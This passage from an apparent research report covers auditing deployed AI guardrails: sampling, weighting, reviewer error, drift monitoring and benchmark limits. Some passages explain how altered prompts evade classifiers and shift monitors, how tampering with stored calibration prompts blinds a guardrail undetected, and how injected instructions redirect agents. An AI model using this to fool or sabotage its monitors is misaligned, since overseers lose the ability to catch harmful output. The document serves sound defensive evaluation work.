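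Measuring misses precisely takes a lot of reviewing time even without any such breakdown. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu (2019) describes how YouTube estimates the share of its videos that break its rules. Liu's rule of thumb is that an estimate needs about 100 positive examples to have a relative error of no more than 20%. By that rule, the homework company's reviewers would have to read about 120,800 passed messages, which would take around 670 hours at 20 seconds each.

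### Weighting what reviewers find

When the company combines its two samples, it has to account for their different sampling rates. It reviewed about one in 94 flagged messages but only one in 453 passed messages, so each unsafe message found in the passed sample represents more of the traffic. Suppose reviewers found 45 unsafe messages among the 1,000 flagged ones and two among the 2,000 passed ones. The guardrail flagged 45 of the 47 unsafe messages they found, but reporting its recall as 96% would be an overstatement because that calculation gives the misses too little weight.

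The remedy is to weight each reviewed message by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated number of unsafe messages = Σ (yᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if reviewers judge message i unsafe and 0 if they judge it safe, and qᵢ is the probability that the company selects it for review. The 45 flagged messages stand for about 4,220 messages (45 × 93.8), and the two misses stand for about 906 (2 × 453). Estimated recall is 4,220 ÷ (4,220 + 906), or 82%, which is much closer to the true 85%.

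*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that decides which images can skip human review and calculates its miss rate in this way. Reviewers label the images it escalates by default, but see only a sample of those it passes, so the engineers store each image's audit probability with its label. They also cap extreme weights and report the unweighted figures as a check.

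#### Choosing messages by score

Weighting also lets the company look harder where misses are more likely. A message with a score just below the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one with a score near zero. Suppose the passed messages fall into two bands, and the company reviews 1,000 from each:

| Passed messages | Number | Misses among them | Reviewed | Messages each review stands for |
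|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scores just below the threshold | 30,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Lower scores | 876,200 | 150 | 1,000 | about 876 |

Reviewers should find about 20 misses in the upper band, which scale up to an estimated 600. In the lower band they will find none in about five audits out of six, and the total estimate will be around 600, which is too low. In most of the remaining audits they will find one, and the estimate will be nearly 1,480. The estimates average the correct 750. Their typical error (standard deviation) is about 390, compared with 580 for a purely random audit of the same size. A random audit would need around 4,600 reviews to get its typical error that low.

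Liu derives the rule that messages should be sampled in proportion to the square root of their expected violation rate. Messages in the upper band are about 117 times as likely to be misses as those in the lower band, so the company should sample them at about 11 times the rate. That works out at 540 reviews in the upper band and 1,460 in the lower, which gets more because it holds so many more messages. The typical error would be about 350. Spending nearly all the reviews near the threshold would give a worse estimate. With 1,900 reviews in the upper band and 100 in the lower, a single miss in the lower band would stand for 8,762 messages, and the typical error would be about 1,150, twice that of the random audit.

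Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which samples items according to their views multiplied by a risk score. Across three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone. In a simulation, using the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. But raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest items, made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score.

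An inaccurate score can still produce an unbiased estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much worse at separating good content from bad, the average estimate barely moved, but the margin of error grew by 63%. An auditor can therefore use the guardrail's own scores to choose which messages to check, provided that every message has some chance of selection. Liu recommends drawing 10% to 50% of the sample without regard to the score, because people who upload bad videos may learn to make ones that score low.

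Meta applies the same idea using location instead of scores, sampling more views from the parts of its platforms where violations are more common. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine grouping with scores. They divide the data into groups, give each group its proportional share of the reviews, and favour suspicious items within each group. On one set of images, this was about nine times as efficient as random sampling, but on another dataset, sampling by score alone did better. None of the public datasets they used contains guardrail traffic. The homework company might group messages by language, so that a few hundred messages in Welsh would still be represented in the audit.

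An installation that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", like the Llama Guard wrapper described earlier, would need a second classifier to supply the scores for score-based sampling.

### When reviewers are wrong or disagree

The example so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Because misses are so rare, even a low rate of reviewer error can badly distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly label one in 1,000 safe messages unsafe, the 905,450 safe messages that passed will add about 905 false misses a day to the estimate, more than the 750 real ones. Estimated recall then falls from the true 85% to about 72%. If they mislabel one safe message in 100, it falls to about 34%.

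Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction, named after the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here f is the reviewers' false positive rate and r is their recall. In the first case above, the measured miss rate is 0.183%. If f is 0.1% and the reviewers never overlook an unsafe message, the formula gives 0.083%, which is correct. But the company has to know f very precisely. If it believed that f was 0.15%, it would estimate about 300 misses a day instead of 750. Pinterest estimates these error rates on items drawn by the same sampling method, since reviewers may do worse on the kinds of content that make up most of the real sample.

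Having three people judge each message and taking the majority removes most errors only if their mistakes are independent. In that case, reviewers who each mislabel 1% of safe messages would together mislabel about 0.03%. But real mistakes cluster, because three people who read an ambiguous policy the same way will all mislabel the same messages. According to Dobi and colleagues, the false positives of Pinterest's labelling system are mostly borderline content and rarely plainly harmless. The homework company would have the same problem with history questions about massacres.

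It takes less work to send only the apparent misses to an expert for a second opinion. An audit of 2,000 passed messages produces only a handful of these, so the expert can study each one closely and record whether the policy itself was unclear. This removes most of the misses that the first reviewer flagged by mistake, but it can't recover the real misses that the first reviewer overlooked.

Using a language model to label messages makes much larger samples affordable. Pinterest cut its cost per label by about 95% this way, and it checks the model's labels against human ones on a random subsample. But a model's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it will identify rare misses. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) used GPT-5-Nano to judge what a safety policy forbids, and the model agreed with human labels on 92% of items in one dataset and 93%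 in another. Those rates are respectable for test sets with plenty of unsafe material. In the homework company's audit, however, only 0.083% of messages are misses. If a judge disagreed with people on 7% or 8% of those messages, and even a small part of the disagreements were safe messages labeled unsafe, these false alarms would far outnumber the real misses.

The timing of reviews can also distort the estimate. Liu warns that violations may take longer to confirm because they need extra steps, so a company that calculates its figures before reviews are finished may undercount violations.

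### Appeals and complaints

Appeals are easy to collect, but the people who appeal are not a random sample of those the guardrail affected. Suppose the homework company blocks every flagged message, and that 1% of wrongly blocked pupils appeal, along with 5% of rightly blocked pupils, who hope the company will lift the block by mistake. The company will receive about 1,110 appeals a day and should uphold 81% of them, although more than 95% of all its blocks are wrong. If the pupils had different habits, the appeals could just as easily overstate the share of wrong blocks. Many pupils will rephrase the question instead of appealing, and young children may not know that they can appeal.

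Appeals also don't reveal any of the 750 misses, because a pupil whose unsafe message went through has nothing to appeal. User reports could reveal some, but Dobi and colleagues note that people often don't report harmful content, especially if they were looking for it. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that went to violating content was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. The problem is probably worse for a chat assistant, where often the only person who sees a dangerous answer is the one who asked for it.

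Complaints are still useful for discovering kinds of error, but not for measuring how common they are. The homework company learned from teachers' complaints that its assistant was refusing history questions, which a random audit of flagged messages might have taken longer to reveal.

### Running the guardrail silently

When a guardrail blocks a question, the main model produces no answer, so reviewers can't check whether the answer would have been harmless. The user may then reword the question or leave, so the guardrail also changes the traffic that the company is trying to measure.

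A company can avoid this by first running the guardrail silently, so that it judges every message but stops none. The homework company did this in June and logged the verdicts. Some commercial products have a setting for it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, added a "detect mode" to its proprietary guardrails for testing safeguards before deployment (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications*, 2025). According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the guardrail in this mode returns what it detected but takes no action.

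If the company stores scores during the silent period, it can also work out which of the same messages other thresholds would have flagged. A higher threshold might reduce the 89,550 false alarms to a number that teachers would tolerate, and the company could use the reviewed sample to estimate how many more unsafe messages would get through.

While the new guardrail runs silently, it protects nobody. Over three weeks, the homework company's guardrail would correctly flag about 89,000 unsafe messages, and the company would let them all continue. Gao and colleagues at Pinterest avoided most of this problem by running their new system silently for three weeks alongside the old one. Pinterest kept enforcing the old system's decisions until the new one had passed its checks.

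Silent running also can't show how people will respond to being blocked. Someone who wants bomb-making instructions and gets a refusal will probably try other wordings, and some may work. A company that measures recall during silent running may therefore overestimate the guardrail's recall against determined users.

### Watching for change without labels

An audit describes only the traffic of the days it covers, and that traffic can change as pupils pick up new slang and jailbreaks or the company opens in another country. Repeating a large audit every week is expensive, so researchers have looked for signs of distribution shift that a computer can detect without anyone labelling messages.

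The simplest sign is a change in the guardrail's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set. It raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much, as measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between their cumulative distributions). The 800 test runs combined four classifiers (including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma), five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions. In each run, the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as reworded harmful requests, prompts in Singlish or known jailbreaks.

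In 86.8% of the cells, the monitor succeeded, raising an alarm after the shift began and none on a matching stream without a shift. With the smaller window, it detected the shift after about 40 messages on average, but the delay varied with the combination of classifier and shift. Using Llama Guard's scores, it detected rewording after about 70 messages and attacks with odd strings of characters after 28. With one of the smaller classifiers, it detected rewording sooner than the odd strings, so a monitor tuned on one guardrail may work poorly on another.

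This was a much easier task than the homework company's. The traffic went from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and any classifier that works at all will score the two kinds differently. The monitor therefore detected a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. An alarm could even mean that the guardrail was correctly flagging a wave of attacks.

The reverse case, a missed attack, is more worrying. Leong also streamed 22 prompts that another program had altered to fool a particular classifier. Most scored close to zero, as harmless prompts do, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The attacks that do the most damage to a guardrail may therefore leave its scores looking normal.

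Ordinary variety causes the opposite problem. Leong calibrated the monitor on fairly uniform harmless prompts, then tested it on a more varied harmless mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. False alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Leong ran this test on only one of the classifiers. A company can reduce the problem by calibrating on a good sample of its own traffic, which for the homework company would have to include term time and the holidays.

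Sometimes a guardrail fails by returning no score. Leong tested general-purpose reasoning models as safety classifiers and capped their output at 16 tokens. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used all 16 tokens on reasoning and gave no valid score in any of 100 attempts each. If the software around the model turns an empty answer into a default score, the log will look complete even though no check took place. The same could happen with gpt-oss-safeguard, which also reasons before it answers, so a company that uses it should count empty answers separately.

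#### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

Sandoval and Topcu try to measure accuracy more directly. Their method uses the classifier's internal state, the numbers inside the model as it reaches a verdict, to estimate the probability that the verdict conflicts with the company's own policy. It uses one small statistical model for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, because the first kind can only be wrong by missing a violation and the second by blocking something harmless. The monitor raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become persistently more common than in normal traffic. It needs labelled examples for setup but not during monitoring.

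They tested the monitor on recorded traffic checked by Llama Guard 3. After 2,000 normal items, they added material from one of ten harm categories left out of the monitor's training data, and steadily increased its share towards 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic, after about 420 of the new items would have arrived. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs on normal traffic. A simple test of the classifier's scores, similar to Leong's, also detected the new material in all 100 runs. It did so slightly later, typically when the new category made up 13.4% of traffic, but raised no false alarms.

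The more elaborate method wasn't clearly better at raising alarms, but it also helps correct errors afterwards. Each alarm triggers an audit of new items, and the resulting labels are used to retrain the small models, which can then overturn the classifier's likely mistakes. In 79 of 100 cases, this brought the system back to its earlier standard within the budget, usually with 600 labels. The method particularly suits open-source guardrails, because a company can read the internal state of a model it runs itself, but not that of most hosted services.

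Either alarm would probably come too late for the homework company. Only 0.5% of its messages are unsafe, so a new type of attack could double the number of unsafe messages while making up only about 0.5% of traffic. The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several new categories one after another, two of the five sequences ended with a category that never raised an alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so they couldn't tell whether that category was doing any harm.

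#### When the right answer changes

A label-free monitor cannot detect a change in which verdicts are correct if the messages stay the same. The homework company might decide that its assistant should no longer discuss diets with pupils. Pupils would ask the same questions about diets and the guardrail would give them the same scores, but many verdicts that used to be right would now be wrong.

Priye and colleagues simulated this kind of change using data from a system that sorts customers' requests by intent, not from a guardrail. They turned 2.5% of the confident, correct decisions into errors and left the requests unchanged. Even with labels for 5% of the traffic, their monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A company that changes its policy should therefore re-label its old audit sample under the new rules straight away rather than wait for an alarm.

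### Thresholds that fail after a model update

Some changes happen on a known date, so the company can test for them directly. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies guardrails that take the main model's internal state as input instead of the text. Such a guardrail takes little compute to run, but its inputs change when the developer updates the main model.

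Shire and Kim set each guardrail's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the main model with a later public version without changing the guardrail or its threshold. They tested 18 combinations of a model update and a dataset. In ten of them, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one other combination, the guardrail became far too lenient, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%.

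AUROC, a common laboratory measure, would not have revealed any of this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If an update adds the same amount to every score, AUROC stays the same because the order of the prompts does, but many harmless prompts may now score above the threshold. In these 18 cells, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

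The company can fix this by keeping a set of prompts known to be harmless, running them through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that again flags 1% of them. In the nine cells from the first part of the study, this brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels.

Llama Guard and similar classifiers take text as input, so an update to the main model doesn't shift their scores as directly, though it can change the replies they classify. If a company replaces Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4, or with a quantised copy, its old threshold may no longer give the same error rates. Running the stored prompts again would be a sensible precaution then too.

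The stored prompts need protection from tampering. Shire and Kim replaced ten prompts in a set of 1,000 with harmful prompts that score especially high. This raised the new threshold so far that the guardrail caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts, but its false positive rate, measured on the same stored set, would still have looked correct.

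## What has been reported about performance in real use?

Published figures on guardrail accuracy come from three sources. Most come from curated tests, for which researchers collect or write the messages themselves. Some come from tests on data sampled from a real product, which resembles what the guardrail will face. The most useful come from live operation, where people check the guardrail's decisions on current traffic. Very little of the published evidence comes from live operation, and even IBM's fairly detailed account of a live deployment includes no count of misses or false alarms.

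### Curated tests

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 open guardrails on 79,331 English prompts from four public datasets. It ranked them by recall, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. The false positive rates below follow from the paper's recall and precision figures.

| Rank | Guardrail | Parameters | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
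|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Qwen3Guard | 4B | 84.0% | 46% |
| 2 | Nemotron Safety | 8B | 77.3% | 31% |
| 3 | WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 33% |
| 4 | MD-Judge | 7B | 70.9% | 31% |
| 5 | Granite Guardian | 8B | 68.8% | 25% |
| 6 | DynaGuard | 8B | 66.6% | 24% |
| 7 | DuoGuard | 0.5B | 63.6% | 24% |
| 8 | EthicalEye | 270M | 60.3% | 36% |
| 9 | PoliteGuard | 110M | 58.7% | 54% |
| 10 | GuardReasoner | 3B | 51.1% | 22% |
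| 11 | ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 12% |
| 12 | Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33.3% | 11% |
| 13 | gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 7% |
| 14 | MetaHateBERT | 110M | 15.8% | 10% |

Ranking by recall favours guardrails that flag a lot. Qwen3Guard flagged about two-thirds of all the prompts, including nearly half of the safe ones, and a program that flagged every prompt would have ranked above it. The reported false positive rates may also be too low for some models. The paper reports 11% for Llama Guard 4, but one of its charts implies about 27%.

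Qwen3Guard, which labels prompts safe, unsafe or "controversial", also owes its first place to Harsh and colleagues' decision to count "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have dropped to 46.8% and its rank to tenth, while its precision would have risen from 69% to 89%. Deployers make the same choice when they decide how their product handles "controversial" messages.

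Larger guardrails did not have clearly higher recall. Across 14 models, the correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size was 0.21, with a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.67. This sample is too small to rule out either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

About 85% of the prompts, including all the safe ones, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text scored for toxicity by an automated classifier. Harsh and colleagues counted any prompt that scored above 0.5 as unsafe, so most of the test measured how far each guardrail agreed with that classifier about offensive language. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent prompts but only 12% of the profane ones. Profanity isn't among its categories, and a deployer that doesn't mind swearing would consider many of those misses correct.

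#### The same classifier on two kinds of agent test

The 85% recall and 9% false positive rate that the previous section used for the homework company come from Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which tested Llama Guard 3 8B on a curated set of 60 actions that an AI agent might propose, some of which broke rules on matters such as privacy or payments. Ray then tested it on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the simulated agent tasks mentioned earlier. Llama Guard flagged 54% of the 35 goals that an attacker might hide in a web page or email, and 10% of the 97 ordinary user requests.

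With only 35 attacks in the test, the true recall on instructions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. Llama Guard was also given only the text of each instruction, without the agent's earlier steps or the page that contained the attack. Ray attributes the lower recall to the fact that categories of harmful content carry over only partly to the rules an agent has to follow. The same instruction to forward a file may be harmless if the user wrote it but an attack if it came from a stranger's email.

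Ray tested general-purpose models on 123 pairs of proposed actions. Within each pair, the action and wording were identical, and only the source of the instruction differed. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in only 15 and scored both versions equally in the rest. A classifier given only the action could do no better than chance.

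Ray also ran an agent with a guardrail that could block its actions. Over 949 simulated episodes, the 3-billion-parameter guardrail cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's proposed actions, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate paired comparison of 389 episodes, five attacks succeeded only when the guardrail was on, because after a block the agent took a different path where the attack succeeded. Testing a guardrail on a fixed list of messages can't detect this kind of failure.

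#### Error rates in different professions

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guardrails on material from eight fields. They collected more than 150 safety policies from sources such as bar associations, financial regulators and social media companies, then had language models write examples that broke the rules and similar examples that followed them. Their main table gives recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. The recall figures for six open guardrails vary widely by field:

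| Guardrail | Education | Law | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 2 | 31.4% | 86.6% | 82.8% | 36.0% | 86.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 19.0% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 7.5% | 69.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 23.1% | 65.8% | 60.6% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 12.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 51.9% |
| WildGuard | 65.2% | 63.8% | 77.1% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 84.4% | 74.3% | 86.0% | 54.6% | 90.0% |

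On these figures, Llama Guard 2 looks better than both of its successors in every field, but its F1 score in law implies a precision of only about 49%. Half the items were safe, so flagging items at random would have given about the same precision. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3 8B had a precision of about 40% in law and a false positive rate of about 73%, so it flagged safe items more often than unsafe ones. Granite Guardian 3B had a precision of about 87% in law, so its high recall there reflects an ability to tell safe and unsafe items apart.

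Llama Guard 3's 19% recall in this test is not a reliable estimate of the recall the homework company would get. The education items cover academic dishonesty, biased teaching material and pupils' privacy as well as unsafe conversations, and the company may want the classifier to catch only the unsafe conversations. False alarms are also likely to be more common in this test than in a real product, because Kang and colleagues deliberately made the safe items resemble the unsafe ones, while most pupils' questions are clearly safe.

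### A test on contributions to a real project

IBM has published a rare comparison of how one detector performs on a laboratory test and on material from a real project. In *OneShield*, DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a set of detectors that IBM uses to screen text for risks such as self-harm, hate and exposure of personal information. They tested the self-harm detector on their own test set and on contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project in which volunteers submit examples for training language models. Each contribution contains background passages, questions and answers, which they scored separately.

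| Data | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IBM's test set | 96.0% | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| InstructLab passages | 37.5% | 100% | 0.24% |
| InstructLab questions | 29.6% | 100% | 0.32% |
| InstructLab answers | 35.3% | 100% | 0.18% |

The detector's precision was much lower on the real contributions, but it wrongly flagged a far smaller share of the safe ones. Precision fell because self-harm was very rare in these contributions, which were written to teach a model facts and skills.

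The perfect recall is probably based on only a few cases. Precision for questions was 29.63%, which is what 8 correct flags out of 27 would give. With only eight true cases, a detector that misses a quarter of all self-harm content would still have about a 10% chance of catching every one. The project's contributors also had little reason to write about self-harm or to disguise it, so the result may not apply to a chat assistant used by distressed teenagers.

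### OneShield in live operation

IBM also used OneShield to screen new contributions to InstructLab. Volunteers submitted their material as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's files. A bot ran the detectors on each one to look for breaches of the project's code of conduct, such as sexualised language, insults, harassment or the sharing of private information. When it found a possible breach, it left a comment and blocked the automatic merge until a member of a triage team of about ten people had checked the contribution.

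DeLuca and colleagues report that the bot had screened more than 1,200 pull requests and that the triage team confirmed potential violations in 8.25% of them. *Deploying Privacy Guardrails for LLMs* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the total as 1,256 over three months, so 8.25% is about 104 pull requests.

This does not establish perfect precision, because neither paper reports how many flags the triage team dismissed. There must have been some, because Asthana and colleagues write that early versions treated historical figures and fictional characters as private individuals whose details needed protection. They also describe the 8.25% differently, as the share of pull requests that the bot flagged for privacy risks, so it is unclear whether the figure counts flags or confirmed violations, and whether it covers the whole code of conduct or only privacy.

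The number of violations the bot missed is also unknown. Its recall was 100% if the other 1,152 or so pull requests contained no violations, but 50% if they contained another 104. Reviewing a random sample of the pull requests that passed would have helped to narrow this range.

Asthana and colleagues estimate that the bot saved more than 300 hours, assuming that a manual privacy review takes 15 minutes. At that rate, 1,256 reviews would take 314 hours, so they seem to have counted every review as time saved, even though people still had to check the pull requests the bot flagged. Excluding those reduces the saving to about 288 hours. The bot saved that time only if the team stopped reading the pull requests it passed, in which case nobody was checking them for problems the bot had missed.

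They also report F1 scores for the personal information detector on material from this deployment, ranging from 0.95 for people's names to 0.78 for national identity numbers. These are more informative than the 8.25% because F1 scores account for misses. However, an F1 score of 0.78 could mean many misses and few false alarms or the reverse, and a project that publishes its contributions would probably much prefer false alarms to misses.

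OneShield has run on IBM's internal AI platform since late 2023, and its accuracy figure there is harder to interpret. Asthana and colleagues report 95% across 26 languages, but they call it an F1 score in one place and a detection rate in another, and a detection rate doesn't account for false alarms. They are clearer about delay, reporting that detecting personal information took about half a millisecond for prompts of up to 150 tokens. That is roughly a thousandth of the delay Cloudflare reports for Llama Guard.

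Even complete figures for OneShield would be weak evidence about open-source guardrails, because IBM trained most of the detectors for its own use. The exception is granite-guardian-hap-125m, a small open model that looks for hateful, abusive and profane language. On InstructLab, the bot most often flagged names, phone numbers and dates, which a different detector finds. Neither paper breaks down the 8.25% by detector, so nobody outside IBM can tell how many of the violations the open model caught.

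### Reports from other operators

The Singapore government runs its own classifier, LionGuard 2, which flags unsafe text in the mixture of languages and slang used in Singapore. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes how the classifier replaced an earlier version on AI Guardian, a government platform through which developers can add it to any service that handles text. On a single ordinary processor it handles roughly 300 tokens a second, so a 150-token question would take about half a second. The paper's account of the deployment does not report how often the classifier has been right on government traffic.

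Operators seem more willing to publish figures on speed than on accuracy. Cloudflare reports how much delay Llama Guard adds, and Wikimedia's engineers recorded detailed response times before they removed gpt-oss-safeguard from their test area. Software can measure speed automatically, but finding errors takes human reviewers, and publishing those errors may embarrass the operator.

Some platforms publish enforcement totals, like the 100,000 actions at Bluesky mentioned earlier. These totals include mistaken actions and leave out cases the system missed. Suppose the homework company blocked 60,000 messages in March and 30,000 in April. The totals wouldn't show why the number fell. Pupils may have been on holiday, in which case the guardrail is working as well as before. Engineers may have raised the threshold, which would mean fewer false alarms but more misses. Or pupils may have discovered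 a jailbreak that the guardrail doesn't recognise.

### Languages and situations that benchmarks miss

Some advice is dangerous only for certain people. A tourist in trouble can safely contact their country's embassy, but a political refugee who did the same might face arrest or deportation. General guardrail categories such as violence and hate would not cover advice to contact an embassy.

Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026) tested three guardrails on this kind of problem. The researchers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, and translated them into Farsi. Three language models answered all 60 questions, and the guardrails judged the answers against English and Farsi versions of a detailed policy. The two versions had the same meaning, so the verdicts should have matched.

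Guardrails often judged the same answer differently when only the language of the policy changed. Glider, which scores answers from 0 to 4, changed its score by at least two points in 78 of 180 cases (43%). A guardrail built on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano reversed its verdict in about 15% of cases. FlowJudge, which scores from 1 to 5, changed its score by two points or more in only three cases. This consistency may not be a sign of good judgement, because FlowJudge gave most answers high scores regardless of the policy's language and was more lenient than the human reviewer.

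The guardrails also gave false reasons for their scores. Glider marked down one answer for misusing names that did not appear in it, and FlowJudge wrongly described another as discouraging the user from seeking medical help. Such errors were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. These explanations could easily mislead a moderator who relied on them to review flagged messages.

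The test was still curated, with realistic questions that did not come from a live service. A single bilingual researcher provided all the human scores. Because of time and memory limits, the team ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of the changes in score could be random.

Another weakness is that a guardrail can't tell from the text alone whether a law is current or a charity exists. Pakzad (2026) tried to address this in a follow-up, *From Evaluation to Guardrails*. At a conference, 35 participants compared guardrails with and without tools such as web search. The two versions reached the same verdict 90% of the time, though this doesn't show that the shared verdicts were right. In one case, the search turned up a factual error that the other version had missed, and the verdict changed from a pass to borderline.

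A guardrail can miss abusive slang even when the policy is simple. *LionGuard* (2024), the paper on the first version of Singapore's guardrail, includes a hateful post built around "CECA", a local term of abuse taken from the name of a trade agreement with India. LionGuard flagged the post, but Llama Guard did not. LionGuard missed another post, which called immigrants "leeches" and which Llama Guard flagged. A few chosen examples can't establish which is better overall, but they suggest that a classifier trained on local speech may have its own gaps.

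### Are benchmarks good enough for choosing a guardrail?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. In *Second Key Update*, an earlier supplement on safeguards, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that important gaps remain in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice. They attribute this partly to the speed at which companies build and release models, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data. Both documents cover safeguards for general-purpose AI as a whole, of which open-source guardrails are a small part.

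A benchmark that doesn't predict a guardrail's exact error rates could still help a deployer choose between tools, provided the tool that does better on the benchmark also does better in the deployer's product. Using a benchmark this way is reasonable because it gives every tool the same items and costs far less than a trial on live traffic. Some rankings are also fairly stable. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard had the highest recall at every toxicity score they used as the cut-off for unsafe prompts.

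The ranking of guardrail models can reverse from one benchmark to another. Harsh and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 2B caught 45% of unsafe prompts, while Llama Guard 4 caught 33%. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had higher recall than ShieldGemma 2B in every field. On material for messaging and posting platforms such as Instagram and X, it caught 55% of violations, compared with 3% for ShieldGemma 2B.

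Attacks can also change which guardrail performs better. Kang and colleagues found that Granite Guardian 5B had a higher F1 score than WildGuard in education and human resources. They then took unsafe items that both guardrails had caught and added text designed to fool guardrails. On average across the fields, Granite Guardian missed 93% of the altered items and WildGuard missed 20%. These miss rates matter more than the F1 scores for a product that attracts determined attackers, but not for one whose users rarely try to get around the guardrail.

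Ray's results show that a good score on fixed text may not carry over to a running agent. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters separated attacks from ordinary requests better than a 3-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.73. But in the running agent, the larger model only reduced successful attacks from 12 to 9 out of 144, while the smaller one stopped all 12. The smaller model did this by blocking 91% of the agent's actions, compared with at most 35% for the larger one. The difference may therefore have come mostly from the thresholds, which deployers have to choose themselves when a benchmark reports only AUROC.

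Benchmarks are probably most useful for ruling tools out. Kang and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 2B caught none of the violations in finance or law, so a bank enforcing similar rules could exclude it. To choose between the remaining two or three tools, the bank could run them silently on the same messages and have reviewers read a random sample of those on which the tools disagree. When two tools agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only the disagreements affect which one makes fewer mistakes. This takes much less reading than a full audit, but it doesn't reveal how many harmful messages both tools miss.

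## What can incident reports reveal about guardrail failures?

Incident reports trace a harm back to its cause. They could therefore reveal the misses that matter most, which an audit of 2,000 messages would almost never include. But the main public collections of AI incidents have no dedicated field for guardrails, so a reader usually can't tell whether a classifier missed the dangerous message, flagged it to no effect, or wasn't in use.

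### How the main collections work

Human editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They attach news articles, court filings and other public sources to a record with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. Four more fields name the system's developer, its deployer, the harmed parties and the "implicated systems". Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

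The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a largely automated collection. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which involve AI. Language models then identify which of these are incidents (actual harm) or hazards (potential harm). The OECD gives two figures for the number found each day, around 10 in one place and 30 in another. A language model also uses three of the articles about each event to write a summary and record details such as the country and type of harm.

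According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label about 1,600 incidents from the AIID's reports by risk, cause and severity. The tracker does not collect incidents of its own, so its agreement with the AIID about an incident is not independent confirmation.

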